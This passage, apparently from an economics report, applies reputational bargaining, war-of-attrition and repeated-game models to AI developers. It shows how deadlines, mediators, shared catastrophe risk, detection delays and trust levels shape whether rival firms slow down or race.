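Negotiators often settle just before time runs out. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) explains this with a war of attrition in which the players must agree before a deadline but do not know exactly when it will come. As the deadline approaches, a player that waits risks losing the other side's offer. If the deadline arrives at rate h, player 2 loses (r2 + h)(1 − a1) per unit of time by waiting, instead of r2(1 − a1), so it is willing to wait only if player 1 concedes correspondingly faster.

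If talks in the earlier example, with demands of 0.6 and 0.7, begin on January 1 and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in December, h jumps from 0 to 12 a year at the start of December. Both sides then concede 121 times as fast. Player 2 still concedes as soon as talks begin with probability 0.53. Of the contests that continue, about 19% end in a deal before December and 57% end in a deal during December. In the other 24%, the deadline arrives first and both sides get nothing.

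A deadline also changes how the players divide the surplus. When commitment is very rare, reputations take so long to build that the contest lasts until the deadline is almost certain to arrive. The risk of missing it is then so large that discount rates matter little. With fixed-demand types, the players reach the Nash bargaining solution, which here is an even split. A developer that discounts at 5% a year, facing a rival that discounts at 15%, would get a share of 0.75 without a deadline and 0.5 with one.

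If committed types can also change their demands over time, the outcome instead approaches that of an alternating-offers game with the same deadline and no committed types. In Abreu and Pearce's model, which had no deadline, adding committed types whose demands change made no difference in the limit.

A player might also be able to set the deadline itself. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Ozyurt, 2015), a player can threaten to leave unless the other side accepts, and the threat is credible because some obstinate types would carry it out. When one player has this option, the deal is unique and efficient, and bargaining power shifts to that player. A developer could have such an option if rivals believed it would start its next training run on a certain date and not return to the talks.

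### Waiting for news

Developers may put off a deal because they expect news that will strengthen their position. *No compromise* (Fanning 2018) studies players who do not yet know how much delay will hurt them later. Fanning and Wolitzky give the example of an election that determines how much each political party will lose by continuing to resist an agreement. In equilibrium, rational players may demand almost everything and then wait for the news, even when committed types are vanishingly rare.

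In a simplified case, two developers each demand 0.95 of the gain and discount at 10% a year. In a year they will learn which of them can no longer wait, and that one will have to concede. Each is equally likely to win, so waiting is worth about 0.45 to each today. Both would prefer to split the gain evenly now.

But suppose player 1 lowers its demand to 0.5. If player 2 waits, it gets 0.95 if the news is good for it and can still accept 0.5 if the news is bad. Waiting is now worth about 0.66 to player 2, so it rejects the even split. To get an immediate agreement, player 1 would have to offer about 0.79 and keep only 0.21, which is less than half of what it can expect by demanding 0.95 and waiting.

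If important news were on the way, such as the result of a large training run or a new law, a developer's refusal to compromise would be weak evidence of commitment, because rational developers would refuse as well.

### Asking an authority to decide

Developers that cannot agree might turn to a court, a government or an international body. In *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, Ekmekci and Zhang (2024) add such an authority to the war of attrition. In their model, committed players have justified demands, and the authority always sides with a justified player against an unjustified one.

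In the main version, only player 1 can challenge its opponent. A committed player 1 gets chances to challenge at random times, at rate γ, and takes the first one. A rational player 1 can bluff by challenging at any time. After a challenge, player 2 either gives in or pays to let the authority decide.

Access to the authority can make player 1 weaker. A committed player would probably use it eventually, so a player that never does begins to look rational. In the example with demands of 0.6 and 0.7, player 1 is the stronger side without access, because its reputation grows at 0.133 a year and player 2's at 0.1. If a committed player 1 would get a chance to challenge once every 20 years on average, player 1's reputation grows at only 0.083 a year while it is still low, which makes player 1 the weaker side when commitment is rare.

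With a rich set of types and very rare commitment, player 1's share approaches

r2 / (max{r1, γ} + r2)

Suppose player 1 discounts at 5% a year and player 2 at 15%. Player 1 gets 0.75 if γ is 0.05 or less, 0.5 if γ is 0.15, and 0.13 if γ is 1, which means a chance comes once a year on average. This split does not depend on what the authority would decide.

Away from this limit, access can help a rational player 1 whose reputation is neither very low nor very high. Player 1 may then bluff more often than a committed player would challenge, so not challenging becomes a sign of strength. But if both sides have frequent access, long delays return even when commitment is rare. Giving developers an easy way to take disputes to a regulator might therefore slow their talks.

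### When a mediator helps

A mediator cannot impose a deal, but Fanning (2019), in *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, asks whether one who knows no more than the two sides can still help. He starts from a method described by the veteran mediator John Dunlop. The mediator proposes a compromise to each side in private and announces it only if both accept. A developer could then accept a compromise without looking weak to a rival that refused it.

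In Fanning's model, this method fails if the mediator is perfectly reliable. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of being committed and every rational player plans to accept. A rational player that accepts and hears no announcement then knows that its rival is committed, so it concedes. A rational rival therefore has a reason to reject the compromise and wait for that concession, so not every rational player would accept.

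The method can work if the mediator sometimes fails to announce a deal that both sides have accepted. If this happens 20% of the time, a player that has accepted but hears nothing thinks there is a 36% chance that its rival is committed, instead of 100%. That player then has less reason to concede, so its rival has less reason to reject the compromise and hope for a concession.

When the two sides are identical and do not mind risk, Fanning finds that even the best mediation helps only if their demands exceed the probability of commitment. Demands of 0.7 with a 5% chance of commitment easily meet this condition. If the players dislike risk, mediation always helps, because it replaces a gamble over who concedes with a compromise.

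In *Optimal Dynamic Mediation*, Fanning (2023) finds that the best mediator asks both sides for their private information immediately but waits before suggesting a deal. The mediator arranges deals between two flexible players sooner than deals that involve a committed one, so a flexible player that falsely claims to be committed has to wait longer. An arbitrator that can impose an outcome does better than the best mediator, but must sometimes impose disagreement. For AI developers, that would mean forbidding a slowdown that both had come to want, and such a ban would be even harder to justify than to enforce.

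Some evidence suggests that mediation works in practice. In a randomized study of custody disputes that Fanning cites, 89% of the mediated cases settled out of court, compared with 28% of the others. This does not show that the mediators helped in the way his model describes, since they may also have calmed the parents or helped them agree on the facts.

### A shared risk of disaster

Holding out may also be dangerous for AI developers, because they keep racing in the meantime. The calculation below is original to this report, but it requires only a small change to Abreu and Gul's model.

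Suppose that until the developers agree, a disaster that would permanently end both sides' payoffs has a constant probability h per unit of time. Agreement removes the danger, and neither developer can change h on its own. A share x agreed at time t is worth something only if no disaster has happened by then, which has probability e^(−ht). Its value today is therefore

x · e^(−rt) · e^(−ht) = x · e^(−(r + h)t)

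Each developer acts as if its discount rate were r + h, so the concession rates become

λ1 = (r2 + h)(1 − a1)/(a1 + a2 − 1)

λ2 = (r1 + h)(1 − a2)/(a1 + a2 − 1)

With a rich set of types and very rare commitment, player 1's share approaches

(r2 + h)/(r1 + r2 + 2h)

If r1 is 0.05 and r2 is 0.15, player 1 gets 0.75 when there is no danger. With h = 0.1, its share falls to 0.25/0.40, or 0.625. The danger makes both sides less willing to wait, so player 1's greater patience gives it less of an advantage. As h grows, each player's share approaches one half, as it does with Fanning's deadline.

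The danger of disaster makes the developers concede faster, but not fast enough to offset the added risk. In the example with demands of 0.6 and 0.7 and discount rates of 10%, a hazard of 0.1 a year doubles both concession rates. Player 2 still concedes at once with probability 0.53. If it doesn't, there is about an 18% chance that disaster comes before a deal. With a hazard of 1 a year, the players concede 11 times as fast as they would without any danger, but the chance of disaster before a deal rises to about 28%.

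Rational developers with these fixed demands can expect the same payoffs as they would without the danger, because faster concessions exactly offset it. Neither developer therefore has a private reason to mind the danger, but nothing compensates everyone else who would suffer in a disaster.

In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, a committed player is expected to use the authority, so rivals learn something about a player who does not. The authority therefore works differently from an added discount rate. A disaster of the kind assumed here is equally likely whether the players are committed or rational, so the players learn nothing about each other from its absence.

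The calculation also assumes that both developers agree on the size of the danger. Suppose player 1 thinks h is 0.01, player 2 thinks it is 0.2, and each knows what the other thinks. Player 1's share then rises from 0.75 to 0.35/0.41, or about 0.85. The developer that worries less gets better terms, so each has a reason to play down the risk in public.

The model's most serious omission is the hazard's dependence on how far development has gone. A constant h makes the first month of talks as dangerous as any month in the tenth year, even though the developers would be training more capable systems throughout. If the danger grew as they raced, waiting would become riskier the longer they held out, and patience would count for less in a long contest. A constant hazard also excludes the possibility that a developer could reduce the danger by slowing down alone, or that its rival's progress could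 make stopping alone pointless.

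## Racing against a rival that may never stop

A committed bargainer will sign a deal that gives it everything it demands, but a developer that is tough in the strict sense won't slow down on any terms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that fear of such a rival can make two rational firms race until disaster strikes, even though both would rather stop.

### How far two rational firms go

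Each firm's level of technology equals the time it has spent in the race, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and the firm keeps earning profit after it stops. Disaster arrives at a rate h(t), where t is the leading firm's technology. This rate never falls as t rises, but it drops to zero once both firms have stopped. Developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, as if disaster struck when the leader crossed some unknown threshold.

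Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that each knows the other is rational. Consider a firm whose rival has just stopped level with it. Let m(t) be the proportional rate at which the firm's profit would grow if it continued alone. Continuing for a short time Δ raises all its future profits by a fraction m(t)Δ, but carries a probability h(t)Δ of losing them all. The firm therefore continues only while m(t) is greater than h(t). Its patience makes no difference, because discounting shrinks the gain and the loss equally. The ceiling on the frontier is the first t at which

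m(t) ≤ h(t)

A firm that reaches the ceiling knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. If it continues, even the best case, in which its rival stays where it is, isn't worth the danger. So neither firm passes the ceiling in any equilibrium. Below the ceiling this reasoning fails, because if one firm stopped, its rival would carry on and pull ahead.

In one example, each firm earns a share of a prize. The prize grows with the firm's own technology at rate β, and γ measures how much being ahead matters. If the firms' technologies are x1 and x2, firm 1's share is e^(γx1)/(e^(γx1) + e^(γx2)). When the firms are level, a small advance raises profit at rate β + γ/2, where β comes from a larger prize and γ/2 from a larger share of it. If the hazard starts at h0 and grows at rate κ, the ceiling is

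ln((β + γ/2)/h0)/κ

Let β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and h0 = 0.2. The ceiling is ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.47, when γ = 1. It is about 1.01 when γ = 0 and being ahead brings no extra share.

The γ/2 comes entirely out of the rival's share. When both firms advance together, their shares stay at one half and only β matters, so two firms that could agree on a common stopping point would choose 1.01 even with γ = 1. The chance of disaster before they reached that point would be 22%, compared with 78% if they raced to 3.47.

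Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the leader always goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never advanced, which here is about 1.91. Every equilibrium therefore has at least a 44% chance of disaster, even though both firms are rational and can see everything. The firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different points below it. They can't stop together any earlier, because each would gain by going on a little after the other had stopped.

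A more dangerous technology can be less likely to end in disaster. Doubling h0 from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the ceiling to 1.73 and reduces the chance of disaster before both firms reach it from 78% to 63%.

### Slow news of a stop

In practice, a firm may not find out for some time that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh model this by having the news arrive after a random delay, at a rate ω called the detection speed, so the average delay is 1/ω. When the news arrives, the firm learns for certain that its rival has stopped, but not when it stopped. Until then, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

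A simpler version of the model makes the effect easy to calculate. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own technology and shrinks at rate c with its rival's. The hazard h is constant and greater than α, so two rational firms that could see each other would stop immediately. Suppose time is in years, with r = 0.1, h = 1, α = 0.5 and c = 0.25. A hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. For each dollar of current annual profit, a firm's future is worth:

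- J = 1/r = 10 if both firms stop now.
- R = 1/(r + h − α + c) ≈ 1.18 if both race forever.
- A = 1/(r + h + c) ≈ 0.74 if it stops alone and its rival never does.
- S = A + (J − A)·ω/(ω + r + h + c) if it stops first and its rival stops on hearing the news.

Until the news arrives, a firm that stops first loses profit as its rival pulls ahead, and it remains exposed to the danger. If its rival plans to race until it hears of a stop, stopping first is better than racing forever only if S is greater than R, which requires

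ω > rα/(h − α + c) = 1/15

Endless racing is therefore an equilibrium when the average delay is more than 15 years, because neither firm can gain by stopping first. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, and both firms would be far better off in it. The critical delay is so long because racing is so dangerous here. If h were 0.6, about seven years would be enough.

With faster detection, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each wants the other to stop first. A firm that races beside a stopped rival until it hears the news can expect

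W = (r + ω)/(r(ω + r + h − α))

With an average delay of one year, the firm that stops second gets 6.88, compared with 4.68 for the firm that stops first. The race becomes a war of attrition, though usually a short one if news travels fast. With a delay of one month, the advantage of stopping second falls to about 0.54, while each firm loses about 0.6 for every month in which both hold out. Under fairly general conditions, the leader's expected overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

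### Three levels of trust

Now suppose that each firm has a probability z of being a tough type, so that trust is 1 − z. With an average delay of two years (ω = 0.5), a rational firm's choices are worth the following:

| What the firm does | If its rival is rational | If its rival is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Stops now, when a rational rival also stops now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Waits for news, when a rational rival stops now | 5.45 | 1.18 |
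| Stops first, when a rational rival waits for news | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Races forever, as its rival does | 1.18 | 1.18 |

If the rival is tough, the firm loses R − A, or 0.44, by stopping, because it gives up its own progress without reducing the danger. If the rival is rational, the firm's gain from stopping depends on what it expects the rival to do.

Suppose the firms expect each other to stop now if they are rational. Each could instead keep racing until it had proof that the other really did stop. Stopping now is the better choice if (1 − z)(J − W) is at least z(R − A), or

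(1 − z)/z ≥ (R − A)/(J − W) ≈ 0.096

If a firm instead expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop, stopping first pays only if

(1 − z)/z > (R − A)/(S − R) ≈ 0.211

The left side of each condition is the odds that the rival is rational. The two thresholds correspond to trust of 8.7% and 17.4%, and they divide the possible levels of trust into three zones:

- With low trust, below 8.7%, every equilibrium races to disaster.
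- With intermediate trust, from 8.7% to 17.4%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- With high trust, above 17.4%, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and endless racing by two rational firms becomes unlikely in every equilibrium.

In the low zone, one firm would have to stop first without having heard any news. Fudenberg and Koh compare stopping first with waiting for news under each possibility: the rival may be tough, may be rational and still racing, or may have already stopped without the news having arrived. Below the lower threshold, waiting is better on average whatever the firms expect of each other, so neither stops first, no news arrives, and both wait forever.

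At intermediate trust, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At 10% trust, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop now gets 1.67 by stopping and 1.60 by waiting. But if it expects even a rational rival to wait for news, it gets 0.99 by stopping first and 1.18 by racing.

High trust rules out certain disaster, because a firm that expected everyone to race forever would do better to stop first. Suppose a rational firm 1 never stops with some probability. If that probability is high enough, firm 2 will still think after a long silence that firm 1 may well be rational and waiting for news, so firm 2 will stop. Both firms can therefore keep racing forever only if each is fairly unlikely to do so. The probability that two rational firms never stop is at most

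((R − A)/(S − R))² · (z/(1 − z))²

This is 4.4% when trust is 50% and 0.05% when trust is 90%. But a tough firm never stops, so in this model disaster is certain if either firm is tough. At 90% trust, 19% of pairs include at least one tough firm, which makes tough firms a far greater danger than the fear of them.

### How faster detection can make things worse

If each firm learns sooner that its rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, which undermines an equilibrium in which both firms stop together.

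In the example, suppose trust is about 8.3%. If the average delay is more than about 2.3 years, waiting for proof is bad enough that rational firms can stop together. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof, but the news is still too slow for either to stop first, so in every equilibrium they race to disaster. If the delay is less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two rational firms no longer necessarily race endlessly.

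This reversal happens only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. At higher levels of trust, faster detection moves the firms straight from the intermediate zone to the high one. When trust is below 4.7%, no detection speed helps, because the rival is too likely to keep racing even if it sees the other firm stop at once.

When detection is instant, a firm loses nothing by checking whether its rival has stopped, so even a slight doubt about the rival prevents both from stopping at the same time. Instead, one has to stop first and the other has to follow.

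### What these results assume

The trust zones apply to firms that would already prefer to stop together. The hazard is constant and, from the start, exceeds the gain from further progress, so the firms never pass through an earlier stage in which both want to continue. The two firms are identical, start level, and trust each other equally, and news is never wrong. The formula for the lower threshold requires ω to be at least c, and the middle zone exists only if that threshold is below the upper one. Otherwise, disaster is certain up to the upper threshold, and the high-trust result applies beyond it.

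The paper also requires r to be greater than α − c. Its numerical example, used above, does not meet this condition, but the formulas still hold because the hazard is large enough to keep the value of racing finite.

In that example, disaster is certain only if z is above about 88%, whatever the detection speed. With other numbers, a small chance that the rival is tough is enough. Suppose α and c stay the same and the average delay is still two years, but the hazard is only 0.51 and firms discount at 50% a year. A firm that waits for proof now loses just 0.02 if its rival has stopped, because the danger barely exceeds the gain from racing on. If its rival is tough, it loses 0.52 by stopping. If z is above about 3.7%, the firms then race to disaster in every equilibrium, and each gets 1.32 instead of the 2 it would get if both stopped.

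Distrust keeps rational firms from stopping together only in the unusual case where the danger barely justifies stopping, detection is slow, and the firms are impatient. When the danger far exceeds the gain from racing, they can stop together even if they trust each other very little.

The results also depend on the danger disappearing when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a technology remains dangerous after development ends. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from growing further, and the rule for the ceiling becomes

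m(t) ≤ h′(t)/(r + h(t))

where h′(t) is the speed at which the hazard is rising. In the contest example with γ = 1, the left side is 0.8 and the right side can never exceed 0.4, so the ceiling of 3.47 disappears. A higher but equally steep hazard makes firms less willing to stop, because they have less future profit left to protect.

### Sharing a gain and ending a danger

A reputation for commitment wins a bargainer better terms because the other side gives in once it is convinced that the bargainer is committed. But a firm in this race stops only if it is sufficiently convinced that its rival is not committed, so having that reputation keeps the other firm racing.

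The difference is that giving in to a tough rival doesn't help a firm in this race. A bargainer that concedes still gets a share, and an entrant that stays out of a tough chain's market avoids a loss. But a firm that stops while a tough rival continues gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 it would get by continuing, and the disaster is just as likely. A rational firm therefore wants its rival to know that it is rational. If both firms are sure that the other is rational, they can stop together and get 10 each.

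Making the disaster more likely does not change a firm's choice against a tough rival. R is greater than A however large h is, because the hazard is the same whether or not the firm stops. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar result in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, in which the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe harms both players whichever one deploys first, so it does not affect either player's decision about when to deploy. Tan concludes that neither a greater catastrophe nor a smaller disaster that serves as a warning would slow the race. This conclusion depends on the rival going ahead anyway. In the contest between two rational firms, where one firm stopping leads the other to stop, a higher hazard lowered the ceiling.

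Each firm would again have a reason to seem tough if one firm's stopping alone lowered the hazard for both, because the race would then be much like a game of chicken. With the numbers above, a firm facing a tough rival would rather stop alone if this cut the hazard by more than half. A rational firm that could pass for tough might then get its rival to stop, and race on alone at the lower risk.

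How to model a developer that says it will never slow down depends partly on whether it would accept a deal on its own terms. If it would stop in return for keeping its lead, its refusal is a demand, and its rivals can end the danger by conceding that lead. If it would refuse even that deal, no concession from its rivals would make it stop.

### If pauses can be reversed

Stopping for good is an extreme choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and resume, or develop at any speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at its own fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level there is a hazard, which continues during a pause until safety catches up. Both firms are rational, and in the main version each sees the other's capability.

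Suppose both firms start at the safe level. They can race, or they can pace development by keeping to speed g, which involves no risk. With the same profit formula as before and a constant hazard h above the safe level, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − c)) and racing is worth 1/(r − (α − c) + h). Pacing is at least as good if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − c)

The right side is the growth in profit that both firms give up by going slower. If α = 0.5, c = 0.25 and g = 0.5, it is 0.125. If the hazard is below this threshold, firms that respond only to current capabilities and the current state of safety cannot stay at the safe pace forever in any equilibrium.

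A second cutoff determines whether constant racing can be an equilibrium. A leader at the safe level that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 0.25, but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If h exceeds 0.25, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. If h is between 0.125 and 0.25, both pacing and racing are equilibria, so the firms could still end up in a race that neither wants. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping to a safe speed. If safety research advanced at a speed of 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.025 and 0.05.

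If the firms delay too long, they may never pause. Suppose the hazard is 0.2, the discount rate is 30%, and the two firms are equally advanced but already above the safe level. They can pause until safety catches up, but the danger continues while they wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, they pause only if they are no more than about 0.62 above the safe level, which is how far about 15 months of racing would take them from that level. If they are further above it, they race forever.

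Firms can also use the threat of a race to enforce a safe pace. Each firm keeps to speed g as long as the other does, and both race forever if either departs from it. A conditional type follows the same rule, but here rational firms choose it. If the hazard is low enough for the threat of racing to be credible, pacing can last if and only if it is worth at least as much to each firm as racing.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if r + h is less than α and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, some equilibria give both firms higher payoffs than safe pacing does. In these equilibria, one firm develops beyond the safe level first, and its rival does so later. Both firms may prefer this arrangement, but it exposes everyone else to a danger that safe pacing would avoid.

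Hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to maintain. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only when the firm deploys it, after a delay of L years. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival sees anything, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. With a hazard of 0.2 and the other numbers as before, pacing is sustainable for delays of up to about 4.5 years. The limit falls to about 1.2 years at a hazard of 0.15 and to less than three months at 0.13. If h is at least (1 − g)α, pacing is sustainable at any delay, because racing ahead isn't worth the danger even if nobody notices.

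Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. In their model, earlier detection always helps, but in *Racing to Ruin* it can also destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop. That harm arises because each firm doubts that the other will ever stop, and Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out tough types.

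Reversible pauses would probably make such doubts less damaging. In the first model's example, a firm that stops for good beside a tough rival loses 37% of what racing would have been worth. If it could resume after three months, it would lose at most 12%. A firm could then use a short pause to find out whether a rival would stop too while losing fairly little, provided the rival could see the pause and respond before it ended.

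## Reputation across successive races

AI developers race again with each new generation of models, and each has seen what its rivals did last time. Restraint in one generation can therefore change what rivals expect in the next. Suppose each generation is a round of a game with these payoffs (the developer's first):

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
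| Developer races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma because racing earns a developer 1 more than slowing down, whatever its rival does. It fits generations in which the danger is still fairly low. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, racing alone would be worth less than 3.

If both developers are known to be rational and everyone knows there will be N rounds, they race in all of them, for the same reason that Selten's chain store never fights. Each developer earns N when it could have earned 3N.

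### A rival that may reciprocate

People who play this game in experiments often cooperate for a while. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) explain this by supposing that one player may follow a rule called tit-for-tat, which is to slow down in round one and then copy the other player's previous move. This conditional type is forgiving because it slows down again as soon as its rival does.

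Let p be the probability that the rival is of this type, and suppose that rational rivals always raced. A developer that also raced throughout would earn N against a rational rival and N + 3 against a conditional one, which it would catch off guard once. It could instead slow down in round one, match the rival's last move after that, and race in the last round. That plan earns N − 1 against a rational rival and 3N + 1 against a conditional one, so it is the better plan if

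2(N − 1)p > 1 − p

This takes at least 11 rounds when p is 5%, but six are enough when p is 10%. Constant racing therefore cannot be an equilibrium in a long game.

In fact, constant racing is not an equilibrium with three or more rounds, however small p is. The developer could race in round one and see what the rival does. If rational rivals always race, a rival that slows down must be conditional, so the developer can slow down in round two, accept one round of retaliation, and cooperate until the last round. This strategy earns the same as constant racing if the rival is rational and 2N − 4 more if the rival is conditional.

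A rational rival would also do better to slow down at first and act like a conditional type. If it races when a conditional type would not, it reveals that it is rational, and both sides race from then on. The one-time gain from racing is fixed, but the value of being thought conditional grows with the number of rounds left. Kreps and colleagues use this to prove that the number of rounds in which anyone races has an upper limit that does not depend on N, the total number of rounds.

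With these payoffs and p at 5%, the proof shows only that a rational rival is sure to imitate the conditional type while more than 102 rounds remain, and nobody expects that many generations of models. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the true threshold is probably much smaller. Andreoni and Miller tested the model on human players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of how people played.

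Doubts about a rival's preferences have a weaker effect. Suppose each developer thinks the other might prefer a joint slowdown to racing alone, perhaps because it takes the danger more seriously. Kreps and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both slow down until the last few rounds. In that equilibrium, if either developer races even once, the other concludes that it does not have this preference. But constant racing is also an equilibrium, and it is the only one if just one developer's preferences are in doubt. A developer known to take the danger seriously would therefore get no cooperation from a rival known to prefer racing alone.

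### Why restraint breaks down near the end

Every rational developer races in the last round. In the round before, a rational rival races too, since it has no future cooperation left to protect. A developer unsure of its rival's type loses 1 by slowing down in that round, but if the rival is conditional, slowing down lets the developer race alone in the last round and get 4 instead of 1. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the developer thinks the rival is conditional with probability at least 1/3.

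If p is 5%, the rival's reputation has to rise a long way to reach 1/3. Before the end, rational rivals must therefore start racing some of the time, much as a rational chain store starts sharing markets in its last few towns. Kreps and colleagues call this end play very complex and do not describe it in full.

The effect of a decisive final race depends on whether the developers know when it will come. Suppose they do, and that racing alone in the last round is worth 41 instead of 4. A developer will then slow down in the second-to-last round if it sees even a 1 in 40 chance that its rival is conditional, because it wants the rival to hold back in the final race. Restraint therefore lasts longer, but it is a poor guide to what a developer will do in the final race, when the stakes are highest.

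Now suppose any round might be decisive. The first developer to race alone gets 40 and ends the contest, while two developers that race together earn 1 each per round for at most ten more rounds. If both plan to slow down now and race in the next round, and each thinks the other is a conditional type with probability 5%, waiting is worth at most 3 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5. Racing now is worth 40. Whichever later round they plan to race in, each does better by racing one round earlier, so rational developers race from the start. The possibility of facing a conditional type does not deter them, because the contest would end before that type could retaliate.

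If no single race is decisive, uncertainty about when the contest will end can help developers cooperate. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, without any committed types. The same departure also makes many other outcomes possible, so the result does not predict that developers would cooperate.

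### Tough, cautious and conditional rivals

A rational developer's best plan depends on which kind of committed rival it might be facing. With 11 rounds and the original payoffs, three plans would earn it the following totals:

| Developer's plan | Tough rival | Cautious rival | Conditional rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race throughout | 11 | 44 | 14 |
| Slow down first, then match, race in the last round | 10 | 34 | 34 |
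| Race first, then test the rival | 11 | 43 | 32 |

If the rival slowed down in round one, the developer tests it by slowing down in round two. If the rival retaliates for the developer's racing in round one, the two then slow down together until the developer races in the last round. If the rival does not retaliate, the developer races from round three onwards.

The possibility of a tough rival does little harm here. Slowing down once lowers the developer's payoff by 1, and the rival's first move reveals whether it is tough. If every rival that is not tough reciprocates, slowing down first is the best of these plans as long as the chance of a tough rival is below 2/3. A rational rival also gains nothing by imitating the tough type, because it would earn 1 a round, the same as if everyone knew it was rational. Tough rivals did much more harm when stopping was permanent or when the race could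 end in disaster before anyone had learned much.

The possibility of a cautious rival makes cooperation harder. A developer that knows its rival will hold back regardless does best to race in every round. If it only suspects this, it has a reason to race once to see whether the rival retaliates. If all rivals that aren't cautious reciprocate, this test is worthwhile when the chance of a cautious rival is above 2/11, or about 18%. Reciprocating rivals then suffer a race they did nothing to provoke.

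In the high-risk case, a cautious rival has the opposite effect. Racing alone yields 2 instead of 4, so the best response to a rival that always slows down is to slow down too. A rational rival might then imitate the cautious type, giving up 1 in the first round to get 3 instead of 1 in later ones. A fixed safety limit can therefore lead rivals to slow down once they are worried enough about the danger, but before that it mostly gives them an opportunity to race ahead.

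### How a reputation wears away

These calculations assume that each developer sees exactly what its rival did. In practice, it might have to infer this from the rival's releases, hiring and chip purchases. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that when others see a player's actions only through such noisy signs, a rational player eventually loses any reputation for behavior that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player was rational.

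Suppose rivals see a reassuring sign 90% of the time when a developer has slowed down and 50% of the time when it has secretly raced, and a worrying sign otherwise. They are 99% sure that the developer is committed to slowing down, and they think a rational developer would secretly race in one round out of ten. The probability of a worrying sign is then 10% if the developer is committed and 14% if it is rational. One such sign lowers the developer's reputation only from 99% to 98.6%.

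A rational developer therefore risks very little each time it races secretly, but the worrying signs add up. If rivals stayed sure that they would never find out whether the developer is committed, they would have to believe that a rational developer behaves just like a committed one, and a rational developer would take advantage of that belief. Cripps and colleagues contrast this with a world where everyone sees every action and a reputation can last forever, because a single lapse would destroy it.

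The decline can be very slow. If the developer kept racing secretly in one round out of ten, its reputation would take roughly 1,150 rounds to fall from 99% to 1%, or 22 years with one sign a week. If rivals expected a rational developer to race secretly in every round, and it did, the same fall would take about 18 rounds. The theorem is about the long run, so it is compatible with the guarantee that a patient player does well on average from the start of the game. For the same reason, we can learn little from it about a contest that might be over in five generations.

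The theorem doesn't prevent a reputation for toughness from lasting, because racing is what a rational developer would do anyway in the prisoner's dilemma. A reputation for unconditional restraint would wear away. A reputation for reciprocating can last only if the developer would still find reciprocating worthwhile after rivals had learned that it was rational rather than committed to reciprocating.

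### Reputations that need renewing

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs some source of fresh doubt about a player's type. One source is a change in the type itself. A developer may get a new chief executive or owner, or come to depend on investors with different priorities, and its past conduct then becomes a weaker guide to what it will do next.

In *Lecture 10*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a model of this kind that Mailath and Samuelson published in 2001. A firm is either competent or inept. Only a competent firm can make a costly effort to improve its product, and customers pay according to the quality they expect. If the firm's type never changes, no pure-strategy equilibrium involves any effort. After a long run of good results, customers would be so sure the firm was competent that one bad result would hardly change their minds. The firm would then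 stop making the effort, and customers would foresee this.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance each period that the firm's type is drawn afresh, with competent and inept equally likely. Its reputation can then never start a period above 95%. If effort leads to a bad result 10% of the time and no effort leads to one 50% of the time, a bad result cuts a reputation of 95% to 79%, whereas it would cut one of 99.9% only to 99.5%. The firm always has something to lose, so it keeps making an effort if the cost is low enough. But there is also an equilibrium in which customers expect no effort and the firm makes none. If the type were drawn afresh every period, customers could learn nothing about the current type from past results, so the firm would make no effort.

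By analogy, some leadership turnover could give a developer a stronger reason to keep proving that it is careful, but constant turnover would make its record worthless.

A developer's incentive to protect its reputation also depends on the kind of news that rivals receive. Wolitzky also covers a 2013 model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, in which a firm's quality depends on its past investment. If customers learn about quality through breakthroughs, a firm with a high reputation stops investing and relies on that reputation. If they learn through breakdowns, a firm with a high reputation keeps investing to protect it, while a firm that has suffered a breakdown stops investing permanently. People learn about safety mostly through breakdowns, because they don't notice the absence of accidents. A developer that had already had a serious public accident might therefore have less reason to be careful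 than one with a clean record.

### When concern for reputation does harm

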